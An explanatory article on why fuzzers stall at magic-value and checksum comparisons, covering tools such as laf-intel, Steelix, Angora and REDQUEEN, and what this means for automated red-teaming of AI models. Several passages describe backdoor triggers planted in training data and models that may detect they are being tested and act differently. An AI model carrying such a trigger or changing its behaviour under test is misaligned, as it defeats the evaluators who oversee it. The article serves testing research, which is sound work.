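# Why fuzzers stall at magic-value comparisons, and what that implies for red-teaming AI models

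## How fuzzing and automated red-teaming search for failures

A fuzzer tests software by running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and saving the ones that make it crash. Automated red-teaming similarly searches for inputs that make a trained AI model behave badly, for example by deceiving its user or helping with something dangerous. Neither search can try every input, because even a 100-byte file has about 10^240 possible contents. The results therefore depend heavily on how the search picks what to try next.

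Fuzzers are known to stall when a program continues only if its input contains one exact value, and software testers have developed several ways to get past this. An AI model might similarly behave well on nearly every input and badly on the few that contain some rare phrase. Whether the testers' methods would help find such a phrase depends on how fuzzing and automated red-teaming search for failures.

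### One cycle of a coverage-guided fuzzer

A blind fuzzer, the simplest kind, changes some bytes of an input at random, runs the program, and repeats. A coverage-guided fuzzer also keeps any input that reaches new code and mutates it further. The best-known is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski wrote while at Google and released in November 2013, according to a University of Wisconsin textbook chapter. Its successor is AFL++. *BullsEye* (Ralli and Coppa, 2026) still treats AFL as the reference implementation, and most newer fuzzers keep AFL's basic loop.

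The loop needs something to start from. A seed is an input that the tester gives the fuzzer at the outset, and it can be a well-formed file or next to nothing. The seeds go into a queue, and then the fuzzer repeats one cycle, which Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, in *REDQUEEN* (2019), describe for the whole AFL family:

1. Pick an input from the queue. AFL favours a small set of short, fast inputs that together still reach everything reached so far.
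2. Mutate it. Early stages flip bits one after another, add small integers, or overwrite bytes with numbers that often cause trouble, such as zero or the largest integer. A later stage, "havoc", piles several random changes on top of each other, and "splicing" joins two inputs from the queue at a random point.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. Record which parts of the code ran.
5. If the run reached something new, add the mutated input to the queue. If not, throw it away.

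The fuzzer saves inputs that crash the program in a separate folder for a human to look at. *The afl-fuzz approach*, a page of the AFL++ documentation, recommends more than 500 runs a second and warns that below 100 the job will probably take a very long time. Most jobs should run for days or weeks.

The tester can also give the fuzzer a dictionary, which is a list of keywords, file headers and other special strings to insert into inputs during mutation. The AFL manual recommends one mainly for wordy formats such as HTML or SQL, where flipping bits rarely produces a valid keyword.

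Step 4 needs more explanation, because the fuzzer's sense of direction comes entirely from there. AFL does not record the full path through the program. It records edges, meaning jumps from one block of code to the next. If one run visits blocks A, B, C, D, E and another visits A, B, D, C, E, both have touched the same blocks, but the second has used the edges B to D, D to C and C to E, which the first never did. To store this cheaply, AFL gives each block a random number and keeps a table of 64 kilobytes. When the program jumps from block *p* to block *s*, AFL adds one to the table entry at

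index = (*p* shifted right by one bit) XOR *s*,

where XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Without the shift, a jump from A to B would land on the same entry as a jump from B to A. Two unrelated edges do sometimes share an entry, and AFL accepts that as the price of speed.

The fuzzer also records roughly how often each edge ran. It sorts the counts into eight ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on up to 128 or more) and treats a move from one range to another as new behaviour. It therefore queues an input that makes a block run twice where it used to run once, but not one that only makes a loop run 48 times instead of 47. It also doesn't queue an input that takes a new path made up entirely of familiar edges at familiar counts.

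AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* shows how much this feedback helps when fuzzing GNU patch, a utility that applies changes to text files. The maintainers mark the document as outdated, but it still gives the clearest account of the design. The seed, a dummy text file, reached 163 edges on its own. Blind fuzzing for a comparable number of cycles reached 265. Keeping inputs that reached new blocks raised the figure to 1,130, keeping those that reached new edges raised it to 2,070, and AFL's full scheme with the rough counts reached 2,597. The exact ratios mean little because they come from one program and one pass over the queue, but the gap between blind and guided search is large enough to be meaningful anyway.

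AFL mutates inputs blindly, with almost no analysis of why a given change had an effect. As in breeding, progress comes from selection: AFL keeps the inputs that reach new paths and mutates them again. On the sample status screen in AFL++'s documentation, the random stages had found 1,903 new paths in 20 million runs, or roughly one in every 10,500. This kind of search can tolerate such a low success rate as long as the successes keep coming and each one is a step towards the next.

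### Input barriers and the SECO format

An input barrier is any check in a program that random mutation almost never passes. The simplest kind checks for a magic value, a fixed constant that the input must contain exactly for the program to continue. Common file formats on Unix systems put one in their first few bytes to identify the file type.

A checksum is a short value computed from data to catch accidental corruption. The sender attaches it to the data, and the receiver recomputes it and compares the two values. One widespread kind is the cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. *Cyclic redundancy check*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes it as a checksum algorithm for settings where accidental changes are expected, and states that it is not a cryptographic hash. A CRC offers no protection against deliberate changes, because anyone can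 alter the data and recompute the CRC, or choose data that produces whatever CRC they like.

A cryptographic hash function also quickly turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* defines it as a function for which it is computationally infeasible to find any input that produces a given output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. A file that carries a hash of its own contents is easy to repair after a change, because anyone can compute the new hash and write it in. It is much harder to pass a check that compares the input's hash with a fixed stored value, because that requires finding an input that produces that value.

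A small file format shows how such barriers stack up in practice. It comes from a 2018 paper on fuzzing by Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer, in *T-Fuzz*, who took an existing test program for compressed files and added a CRC check to it. A file in this format has five fields:

| Field | Size in bytes | What the program requires |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 4 | Exactly the characters "SECO" |
| Keys | 95 | Character codes from 32 to 126, with no repeats |
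| Length | 4 | Nothing; it gives the size of the data |
| Data | As given by Length | Nothing directly |
| CRC | 4 | The same value that the program computes from the data |

The program checks the fields in order. It compares the header with "SECO" and returns an error if they don't match. Then it reads the keys one at a time and stops at the first character that is out of range or repeated. There are 95 codes from 32 to 126, so the field has to list every printable ASCII character once, in any order. Next the program reads the length and the data, computes the CRC of the data, and compares the result with the last four bytes of the file. It calls the function that decompresses the data only if all these checks pass.

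The last function has a stack buffer overflow, a type of bug that attackers commonly exploit, which lets it write past the end of the memory set aside for its results. The three checks neither cause the overflow nor protect against it. A fuzzer that reached the decompression code could find the bug by ordinary means, but to get there it needs a file that has a correct header, a full set of keys and a matching CRC.

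Researchers who compare fuzzers need programs with known bugs, and two collections of such programs dominate the work on input barriers. To build one of them, LAVA-M, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (*LAVA*, 2016) inserted 2,265 artificial bugs into four Unix utilities (base64, md5sum, uniq and who), 2,136 of them in who. Each bug is triggered only when four particular bytes of the input hold a particular value, and each comes with an input that triggers it.

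The other collection comes from the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive, autonomous systems had to find and fix flaws in software they had never seen. The programs contain deliberate flaws, but Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) describes them as complex enough to approximate real software, including games and image processors. Peng and colleagues tested 296 of them.

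### One cycle of automated red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker against their own side's system. When the system is an AI model, the target is a learned policy, meaning a trained model that maps what it observes to actions or text. Today this is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which receives a prompt and produces a reply, but it can also be a network that plays a game or steers a robot. The rules a learned policy follows are implicit in its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, rather than written down by anyone.

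In automated red-teaming, a generator proposes an input, the target model responds, and a judge scores the response. In most current systems, the generator and the judge are also language models. *AdversaBench* (2026) credits Perez and colleagues with showing in 2022 that one language model can generate adversarial inputs for another at scale. Names for the roles vary. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) has an attacker, a victim and an evaluator, while *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) has attackers, targets and a jury of several models.

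Some generators write each prompt from scratch. Others, including *AdversaBench*, apply a fixed set of changes to existing prompts, partly because this makes it easier to tell which change made the target fail. A fuzzer's mutators change files in a similar way, but an edited prompt usually has to remain readable, unlike a file with a flipped bit.

The systems differ more in what happens to the score. In the GFlowNets system it goes back to the attacker model and shapes what that model produces next. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses the scores to train the target as well, so that it learns to resist. Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, puts a person in that place. A researcher writes "seed instructions", plain-language descriptions of a situation to explore. An auditor model turns each one into a conversation with the target, complete with simulated tools, and can roll the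 conversation back to try another line. At the end a judge model scores the transcript on such dimensions as deception and sycophancy, and the researcher reads the worst ones and decides what to try next. (A seed instruction goes to the auditor. It is not an input to the target, as a fuzzer's seed is.)

Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. The first release had 111 built-in seed instructions, which Anthropic acknowledged were too few to explore many edge cases. Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170. These numbers are tiny by a fuzzer's standards, but each seed instruction can lead to a long conversation, and a conversation with a large model takes far more computation than one run of a file parser.

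A judge model's verdict is a less reliable sign of failure than a crash. The operating system reports when a program crashes, but whether a reply is deceptive is a matter of judgement, and a judge model can get it wrong. *AdversaBench* therefore accepts a failure immediately only if all its judges agree, and passes split decisions to one further model. Unlike the SECO parser, a target model can also often detect from oddities in the set-up that it is being tested, and its behaviour may then be poor evidence of how it acts elsewhere.

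The search also depends on how much of the target the tester can see. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, which for a model includes its weights and everything it computes while producing a reply. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Anthropic's first round of Petri tests was black-box because it ran over a public interface. Fuzzing researchers use the same terms, and add "grey-box" for tools such as AFL, which use limited information about the program's inner workings, namely its coverage.

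The failures that are hardest to find involve triggers and backdoors. A trigger is a feature of an input, such as a particular phrase, a date, or a small mark in an image, that switches a model into a different behaviour. A backdoor is a trigger and its behaviour, planted in the model on purpose, for instance by someone who tampered with the training data. A model with a backdoor can pass every test whose inputs don't contain the trigger, much as the SECO parser runs without trouble on every file it rejects.

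### What takes the place of coverage?

The two cycles match closely except at step 4. A fuzzer can detect progress before a crash because new edges show that an input has gone deeper into the program than earlier ones. A language model lacks such a convenient signal because it runs largely the same arithmetic in largely the same order for every prompt. An edge table for the software that runs the model would therefore fill up after a few prompts and then hardly change, even if the replies became very strange.

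Researchers have tried substitutes. The most obvious is the judge's score, which can guide a search when bad behaviour comes in degrees, so that a slightly evasive answer can lead to a false one. Another is novelty. *TriPlay-RL* describes 2024 work by Hong and colleagues that rewards the generator for new kinds of test case, to widen coverage of the model's "behavioral space". With white-box access, a search could also follow the activity inside the network. But if a model behaves perfectly until the whole trigger appears, and half the trigger has no effect, the judge gives every failed attempt the same clean score, and a novel prompt is no closer to the trigger than a familiar one. It is unclear what a search could measure in such a model to detect partial progress.

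## Why a search stalls at an equality check, and how splitting the check helps

In the SECO parser's header check, a mutated file that starts with "SECX" has three of the four characters right, and a file that starts with four random bytes probably has none. Both files fail the comparison, end in the same error branch, and leave the same entries in AFL's edge table, so the fuzzer discards them both.

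The search stalls because a match is very unlikely and a near miss gives the fuzzer no feedback. Neither problem alone would stop the search. A one-byte comparison also gives no feedback on a near miss, but a random byte passes it once in 256 tries on average. AFL also copes well with unlikely successes when it can build on each one, but a comparison of several bytes at once gives it no intermediate successes to build on.

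*Steelix* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two tiny programs that both crash on the input "MAZE". The first compares the whole string in a single step, and the second checks each of the four characters in its own "if". Starting from "XXXX", AFL will eventually produce "MXXX". In the second program, that input passes the first "if" and reaches new code, so AFL keeps it, mutates it into "MAXX", and continues this way until it reaches "MAZE" and the program crashes. In the first program, "MXXX" reaches no new code, so AFL discards it.

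### The arithmetic

Suppose the fuzzer already knows which bytes the program compares, fills them at random, and manages 1,000 runs a second.

| Check | Chance per try | Average number of tries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte | 1 in 256 | 256 | A quarter of a second |
| Four bytes at once | 1 in 2^32 | 4.3 billion | 50 days |
| Eight bytes at once | 1 in 2^64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 million years |
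| Four single bytes in turn | 1 in 256 at each step | 1,024 | One second |

Passing a check that compares *n* bytes at once takes 256^*n* tries on average, while passing one that compares them one at a time takes 256 × *n*. Trying the values in order instead of at random would halve the averages for the large checks, which hardly matters. A thousand machines would need about 72 minutes for the four-byte check, but still 585,000 years for the eight-byte one.

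In practice the fuzzer doesn't know where the magic bytes are. Li and colleagues point out that a real input might have 1,000 bytes, of which only four are magic. If the fuzzer overwrites four neighbouring bytes at a random place each time, the four-byte check takes about 136 years instead of 50 days. With four separate checks, each step requires picking the right byte out of 1,000 and the right value out of 256, so all four steps take about a million tries, or 17 minutes. A real fuzzer would be slower because it also spends time on other inputs and mutations, but the search would still be feasible.

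### Splitting comparisons in the compiler

The most direct remedy is to turn the first "MAZE" program into the second automatically. A programmer known as laf-intel announced a tool for this in August 2016, in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations*. The tool, also called laf-intel, works inside the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. Where the source code compares a four-byte number with a constant, the compiled program compares the top byte first, then the next, and so on, with a branch after each. AFL's ordinary edge table then records each correct byte as new code, so the fuzzer needs no changes.

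According to AFL++'s *laf-intel instrumentation*, the current version splits comparisons of 16, 32 and 64 bits into single-byte comparisons. It also breaks up string comparisons and "switch" statements, which choose among many constants, and can split a comparison of fractional numbers into sign, exponent and digits. AFL++ leaves these features off unless the tester sets the right options before compiling.

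The method needs source code, and it makes the program bigger. Li and colleagues found that laf-intel put 99,866 instrumented locations into the small Unix utility `who`, while AFL's table had only 65,536 entries. So many branches then share entries that the fuzzer can miss progress. The fuzzer's queue also fills with half-finished inputs like "MAXX", which AFL can't tell apart from inputs that reached interesting code. Laf-intel also doesn't help the fuzzer locate the magic bytes.

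### Recording progress without new branches

A fuzzer can also leave the comparison whole and record how much of it matched. Li and colleagues built Steelix to do this for programs without source code. It disassembles the program, finds comparisons of more than one byte, and inserts code that records how many consecutive bytes match, counting from either end. For a four-byte comparison, Steelix stores only five levels of progress, from zero to four matching bytes, instead of all 16 combinations of right and wrong bytes.

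Steelix also uses the progress reports to locate the magic bytes in the input. If changing byte 2 produced a match, the other magic bytes are probably next to it, so Steelix tries all 256 values of each neighbouring byte. When a neighbour matches, it continues in that direction. It drops each partially matching input from the queue as soon as a better one exists, so these inputs don't clutter the queue as they do with laf-intel.

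On five real programs, Steelix made 11.5% fewer runs than AFL-dyninst, a version of AFL that inserts only coverage code into already compiled programs. Working without source slows fuzzing by more than that, because AFL-dyninst is itself slow. In five hours on uniq, a Unix utility that removes repeated lines, the version compiled with laf-intel made 32.6 million runs, AFL-dyninst made 5.3 million and Steelix made 4.5 million. Laf-intel found 24 of the 28 planted bugs in uniq, and Steelix found 7.

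Steelix's gains depended on the program. It covered 21.1% more lines than AFL-dyninst in pngfix, which repairs PNG images, but only 1.5% more in the compression tool gzip. PNG files consist of chunks, each labelled with a four-letter type, and Steelix reached the code for three types that AFL-dyninst never produced. Gzip mostly calculates with its input instead of comparing it with constants. Steelix misses magic bytes scattered across the input, and it is designed to skip comparisons with a function's return value, because these are harder to trace back to the input.

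CompareCoverage, from Google's security team Project Zero, also records partial matches, but it works on C and C++ source code. deps.dev's *googleprojectzero/CompareCoverage* lists the original project as archived, though other fuzzers still use the idea. Andrea Fioraldi, an AFL++ maintainer, adapted it for programs without source code. *Compare coverage for AFL++ QEMU* (Fioraldi, 2019) explains that the emulator running the program adds an entry to AFL's table when the lowest byte of a comparison matches, another when the lowest two match, and another when the lowest three match. A complete match needs no entry because it already leads to a new edge.

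After almost 15 hours on the PNG library libpng, the fuzzer's queue was twice as long as without the feature. The feature is off by default, and Fioraldi warns that on other programs it may change nothing or slow the fuzzer down. It can also waste time and table space on comparisons unrelated to the input, so a later version can restrict itself to comparisons with constants. Emulation is slow even without the feature. Nagy, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, in *Breaking Through Binaries*, put the overhead of tracing coverage that way at more than 600%, compared with 18–32% for code that a compiler inserts.

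The announcement of laf-intel inspired Konstantin Serebryany to add a simpler version, called value profile, to the fuzzer libFuzzer. It counts the bits that differ between the two values at each comparison, which gives finer steps than whole bytes, and treats each count not seen before at that comparison as new coverage. Two random 32-bit values differ in about 16 bits. A fuzzer that flips one random bit at a time in the right four bytes, and keeps each improvement, needs a little over a hundred tries on average to make them match. According to LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation, value profile can halve the fuzzer's speed and multiply the number of saved inputs. It is also off by default.

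Early tests gave mixed results, and Serebryany and Zalewski, who ran them, both called their own benchmarks "crappy". In the 2016 announcement's discussion thread, Serebryany reported over 50% more edge coverage on libpng after a night of fuzzing, but much smaller gains on several other libraries. Zalewski tried a byte-by-byte variant in AFL on two image programs and found a slowdown of about 15% and no clear gain in the first several hours.

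In a later example from the thread, libFuzzer ran without a seed on woff2, a library for compressed web fonts, and was stuck at 24 units of coverage after two million runs. With value profile, it had reached 173 after about half as many runs. A valid font file as a seed would probably have narrowed that gap, because it would have contained some of the right constants. Li and colleagues saw a seed make this kind of difference in a program from the Cyber Grand Challenge whose bug lies behind a comparison with the word "encode". When the seed already led to the encoding code, both Steelix and AFL-dyninst found the bug in about eight minutes. With a different seed, Steelix took about ten minutes, and AFL-dyninst could hardly find it in three hours.

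### Following the distance downhill

Counting matched bytes ignores the size of the remaining error. Chen and Chen (2018), in *Angora*, use it. If a program checks whether *a* equals *b*, Angora defines

*f* = |*a* − *b*|

and searches for an input that makes *f* zero. It uses gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, which repeatedly moves in whatever direction reduces *f*.

Angora measures the slope by experiment because a program has no formula to differentiate. It runs the program once on the original input and once with one value slightly changed, usually by 1, and compares the two distances. If the change made *f* smaller, Angora moves further in that direction. It repeats the measurement for every value that feeds into the comparison, so the number of runs grows with the number of values.

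To keep that number small, Angora first runs a version of the program with taint tracking, which follows each input byte through the computation and records which comparisons it reaches. The tracking is slow, but Angora does it only once for each input it keeps and then makes many fast runs without it. Angora also has to work out which bytes form a single number, because adding 1 to the top byte of a four-byte integer changes the integer by almost 17 million, which would make the measured slope nearly useless.

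Angora needs source code for all this. It can also get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes *f* larger although *f* is not yet zero. It then jumps to a random new value and starts again.

In exchange, Angora can handle values that the program has calculated from the input. LAVA-M contains some of these, which Chen and Chen give as one reason for its large lead over Steelix. Bugs found in the collection, from the two groups' own experiments:

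| Program | Listed bugs | laf-intel | Steelix | Angora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base64 | 44 | 28 | 43 | 48 |
| md5sum | 57 | 0 | 28 | 57 |
| uniq | 28 | 24 | 7 | 29 |
| who | 2,136 | 2 | 194 | 1,541 |

Angora's totals can exceed the number of listed bugs because it triggered 103 bugs that LAVA-M's creators had planted but never managed to trigger. It found the first 1,000 bugs in the program `who` in under five minutes. These figures overstate how well all three tools work in general, since LAVA-M consists almost entirely of the problem they were built to solve. Chen and Chen's comparison on ordinary software is better evidence. In five hours on each of five programs, Angora found between 6 and 52 distinct crashes, and AFL found between 0 and 19.

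### Checks on values computed at run time

Partial feedback helps only if the fuzzer can fix one part of a comparison without spoiling the rest. For a computed value, that depends on where the two sides of the comparison come from.

In the SECO file, the program computes a CRC from the data and compares it with four bytes stored at the end. If the fuzzer leaves the data alone, the computed value stays fixed, and a split comparison lets the fuzzer find the stored bytes one at a time, as it would with a magic value. But whenever the data changes, the fuzzer has to find all four bytes again, which multiplies the number of runs it needs to test each mutation on the code behind the check.

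Splitting the check doesn't help if the program hashes the whole input and compares the result with a fixed constant. Finding an input whose hash has the right first byte takes about 256 tries. To get the second byte right as well, the fuzzer must change the input, and almost any change scrambles the first byte too. It therefore has to get both right at once, which takes about 65,000 tries. Three bytes take about 17 million, and all four take about 4.3 billion, as many as the unsplit check. Steelix skips such comparisons for this reason. Gradient descent doesn't help either, because a small change to the input of a good hash changes the output unpredictably, so the measured slope doesn't show which changes would bring the hash closer to the constant.

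Some real formats combine many computed values. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) is a system of signed records that protects internet routing, and one common type of record states which network may announce which addresses. Schulmann and Vogel (2026), in *Batch Me If You Can*, count at least 51 field values in such a record. At least 16 of them must agree with other fields in the same record or in related ones, and one wrong value ends validation. Schulmann and Vogel spent considerable effort adapting libFuzzer to this format and ran it for three eight-hour sessions. Coverage growth soon slowed, and libFuzzer found no new vulnerabilities. Their own fuzzer, which recomputes dependent fields and signatures after a mutation, found 21, though it also tests many records at once and so gets through far more.

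### How often input barriers are the problem

Magic values are very common. *FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from firmware, the software inside devices such as drones and door locks, and reports magic-value checks in 28 of its 33 programs. These checks are harder than usual to pass in firmware because it often reads its input one byte at a time from different hardware components, so the bytes of a keyword may not be adjacent in the fuzzer's input. Researchers in earlier studies had often patched such checks out of the programs before fuzzing them.

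Duong and colleagues tested nine firmware fuzzers, some on only part of the collection, and gave each ten 24-hour runs per program. Together, the fuzzers triggered 73% of the bugs in the patched programs and 43% in the set with the obstacles left in. Magic values account for only part of that gap, because the second set also keeps long delays and complicated hardware interactions, and the two sets don't contain the same programs.

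A bug in a command console that compares typed text with keywords such as "settime" gives a cleaner test. A fuzzer with CompareCoverage feedback triggered the bug in two of ten runs. Three other fuzzers triggered it in every run, one with a dictionary and two by copying the expected value into the input, as REDQUEEN does. Duong and colleagues name no other fuzzer that could trigger it. So partial feedback can get past this check, but not reliably, and a fuzzer that can obtain the constant directly doesn't need to guess it byte by byte.

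Ordinary software has the same checks. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven programs in the first version of its benchmark check magic values and three use checksums. In 24-hour tests of the latest version, three well-known fuzzers together reached 77 of 127 real bugs but triggered only 43. For the other 34, getting past such checks would not have been enough, because a fuzzer executed the faulty code without meeting the conditions that trigger the bug.

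Fuzzers also stall for reasons other than magic values. To test a library, a fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that passes inputs to the library's functions. If the harness never calls a function, no input can reach it. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a study that attributed 61.7% of blockers, the points where coverage stops growing, to the harness's design. *InsightQL* (2025) reports that most of the top blockers in three popular libraries, including libpng and OpenSSL, don't depend on the input.

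*Not In My Git Yard* (2026) measured how much of the code in 337 changes to 12 open-source projects fuzzers could reach. The average was about 32%, mainly because the harnesses were limited. With modern harnesses, coverage was typically almost complete. A tester whose fuzzer has stalled should therefore probably check the harness before trying laf-intel or Angora.

### What a coverage plateau shows

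Coverage usually rises steeply at first and then ever more slowly, until the curve looks flat. The Good-Turing estimate is a statistical way to check how strongly a flat curve suggests that the fuzzer has found nearly everything. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during wartime codebreaking, and ecologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. Marcel Böhme applied it to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018), treating edges or other program behaviours as species.

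Let *n* be the number of runs so far and *f*₁ the number of edges that exactly one run has reached. The estimated chance that the next run reaches a new edge is

*f*₁ / *n*.

If only one run reached an edge, that run would still have discovered it had it come last. Dividing the number of such edges by the total number of runs therefore gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next run will reach a new edge. If ten million runs include 20 such edges, the chance is about two in a million. At 1,000 runs a second, the tester can expect a new edge about every eight minutes, even if the curve already looks flat.

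The estimate assumes that the fuzzer draws every input independently from the same distribution. A blind fuzzer that mutates fixed seeds comes close to this, but a coverage-guided fuzzer doesn't, because it adds each discovery to its queue, which changes what it tries next. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). They found that estimators designed for blind fuzzing substantially understate the chance of further discoveries, and that a tester who relies on them may stop far too early.

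Testers want to know the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input would expose a bug when none has appeared so far. The 2021 paper proposes the chance of new coverage as an upper bound on this risk. The bound holds only if an input that exposes a bug also adds coverage, and the 34 Magma bugs that fuzzers reached but never triggered are a reason for caution about that assumption.

Running more machines is a poor way off the plateau. Böhme and Falk, in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), studied almost 300 open-source programs using over four years of computing time. They found that twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding linearly more new bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If each additional bug requires a doubling, ten more bugs require about 1,000 times as many machines. This makes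 sense if some of the remaining bugs turn up once in a million runs, others once in ten million, and so on, because each tenfold increase in runs then brings only the next small group within reach.

That result holds for a given fuzzer, but changing the fuzzer's feedback can help where adding machines can't. On woff2, value profile raised libFuzzer's coverage from 24 units to 173 with the same program and no better seed, so the first plateau was due at least as much to the fuzzer's limits as to the program's.

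A single guarded branch shows how little a plateau can rule out. At 1,000 runs a second, a fuzzer completes 86.4 million runs in a day. Even if it knows which four bytes to change, without partial feedback it has only a 2% chance of passing a four-byte check in that time. If none of those runs passes, standard statistics give 95% confidence that the chance per run is below about one in 29 million. This bound is correct, since the true chance is one in 4.3 billion. But neither the branch nor the thousands of edges that may lie behind it have contributed anything to *f*₁.

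The bound also applies only to inputs that the fuzzer generates. An attacker who reads the constant in the program's code can pass the check on the first try. Estimates of rare behaviour in AI models have the same limitation when a user might choose inputs that the tester's distribution almost never produces.

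## Copying the expected value into the input

A dictionary gets a fuzzer past a magic value only if the tester already knows the value. But the running program holds that value in memory when it makes the comparison, so a fuzzer that reads both sides of the comparison can copy the expected value into the input without guessing any of its bytes.

REDQUEEN, the fuzzer that Aschermann and colleagues presented in 2019, copies the expected value into the input. It relies on input-to-state correspondence, the fact that bytes of the input often appear nearly unchanged in the values a program compares. In an example from Aschermann's conference slides, the input is "SEEDVALUE" and the program compares "VALU" with "ABCD". Since "VALU" occurs in the input, those four bytes are probably the ones being compared, so the fuzzer replaces them with "ABCD" and tries "SEEDABCDE".

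### From "TestSeedInput" to "MAGICHDRInput"

The paper's own example adds a complication. A program reads the first eight bytes of its input as one 64-bit number and runs into a bug if that number equals the one spelled by "MAGICHDR". The fuzzer's current input is "TestSeedInput". REDQUEEN then goes through these steps:

1. Run the program once with tracing on, and record both values at every comparison. Here they are "deeStesT" and "RDHCIGAM". Both look reversed because the processor stores the lowest byte of a number first.
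2. Add near neighbours of the expected value. The trace doesn't show whether the program tests for "equal to", "less than" or "greater than", so REDQUEEN also takes the numbers one lower and one higher, "RDHCIGAL" and "RDHCIGAN".
3. Guess how the program turned input bytes into these numbers, and undo it. Reversing the byte order gives "TestSeed" on one side and "MAGICHDR", "LAGICHDR" and "NAGICHDR" on the other.
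4. Search the input for "TestSeed". It occurs once, at the start.
5. Overwrite it with each candidate, which gives "MAGICHDRInput", "LAGICHDRInput" and "NAGICHDRInput".
6. Run the program on each result. "MAGICHDRInput" reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it.

Because of the last step, REDQUEEN's earlier steps don't have to be right every time. A wrong encoding or a coincidental match wastes one run, and the fuzzer discards the result like any other useless mutation.

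Even with this check split into single bytes, a fuzzer given the bytes' positions would need about 2,000 tries on average. Copying the expected value takes one traced run and a handful of ordinary ones, and a long magic value takes hardly any more work than a short one.

A traced run is often 50 or more times slower than an ordinary one. Tracing still adds little to REDQUEEN's total running time, because it traces each input in the queue only once, and a long fuzzing job makes millions or billions of runs from a queue of perhaps a few thousand inputs. Angora saves time in the same way with its taint tracking, but REDQUEEN works on the compiled program without needing source code.

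Programs often compare strings by calling a function, so REDQUEEN also monitors function calls. If a call passes at least two memory addresses, REDQUEEN reads the first 128 bytes at each and treats them like the two sides of a comparison, regardless of what the function does. This helped with `ar`, a tool for archive files, which calls a function named `strncmp` to check whether a file starts with "!<thin>" or "!<bout>". The version of laf-intel tested against REDQUEEN recognised two similar functions but not `strncmp`, so it didn't split the check into smaller ones.

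REDQUEEN also puts the strings it finds into a temporary dictionary for the current input. `objdump`, which displays the contents of compiled programs, looks up a section by name in a hash table. REDQUEEN took the name from the function call, and the random mutation stage later inserted it in the right place.

### Colorization

Step 4 becomes slow when the pattern occurs in many places in the input. The smallest valid image of an ext4 file system, a common disk format on Linux, is 64 kilobytes long and consists mostly of zeros. If the program compares a single zero byte with some constant, more than 60,000 positions match. Trying them all for this one comparison would take about a minute at 1,000 runs a second, and the program makes many comparisons.

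REDQUEEN first makes a "colorized" copy of the input by replacing as many bytes as possible with random ones without changing the program's path. It overwrites the whole input, runs the program, and keeps the random bytes if the coverage table is unchanged. Otherwise, it restores the old bytes, splits the range in half, and tries each half separately, always taking the largest remaining range next. This usually takes a few hundred runs, and REDQUEEN stops after 1,000 steps.

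Colorization keeps bytes that already satisfy a check, because changing them would change the program's path. It randomizes bytes that fail a check, because replacing one wrong value with another leaves the path the same. It therefore relies on the same lack of response to near misses that stalls ordinary fuzzing.

Suppose the input to the "MAGICHDR" program is 32 Zs. The trace shows "ZZZZZZZZ" on one side of the comparison, which matches the input at about two dozen positions. The colorized copy might begin with "QYISLKFY". A second trace shows those eight letters at the same comparison, and they occur only at the start of the copy. REDQUEEN makes a replacement only at positions that match in both versions of the input, so one candidate remains. In the experiments, this filtering typically left about a hundredth as many mutations as AFL's systematic early stages make on the same input.

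### Results on planted bugs and real programs

Aschermann and colleagues tested REDQUEEN on LAVA-M, a collection of planted bugs in four Unix utilities, running it five times for five hours on each program. It found 2,600 bugs, including all but two of the 2,265 listed and another 337 that LAVA-M's creators had planted but considered unreachable. Both missed bugs were in `who`. One of the creators confirmed the 337 from the inputs. Angora, the best earlier tool, had found 1,675 bugs. REDQUEEN took about 25 minutes on md5sum, the slowest of the four programs, and starting from a meaningless string of printable characters worked nearly as well as starting from the first bytes of a proper seed.

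LAVA-M's artificial bugs suit this method almost perfectly because REDQUEEN can copy the values they require. Aschermann and colleagues themselves caution that these bugs don't represent real vulnerabilities.

Programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge are a somewhat harder test. REDQUEEN crashed 31 of 54 at the first attempt, compared with 25 for VUzzer, a fuzzer that tracks how the bytes of every input it generates flow through the program. REDQUEEN reached 40 after its developers added mutations for line-based text and gave it four processor cores for two hours. VUzzer still crashed five programs that REDQUEEN couldn't. VUzzer's developers measured its results themselves, using different seeds and hardware, so the margin is approximate.

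The most informative comparison used eight programs from GNU binutils, a set of utilities for working with compiled code. Aschermann and colleagues ran REDQUEEN and six other tools, including laf-intel, five times for ten hours each, starting from the same meaningless string. They measured every tool's coverage on the same unmodified programs, because laf-intel's extra branches would have inflated its score. REDQUEEN had the highest median coverage on all eight.

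Of the 46 comparisons, each between REDQUEEN and another tool on a single program, 44 showed a statistically significant difference. The exceptions were laf-intel on `objdump` and AFLFast on the assembler `as-new`. AFLFast is a version of AFL that chooses differently among queued inputs. The claim in the paper's introduction of significantly more coverage in all cases is therefore slightly too strong. The meaningless seed also favours REDQUEEN, and starting from valid files would probably have narrowed the gap.

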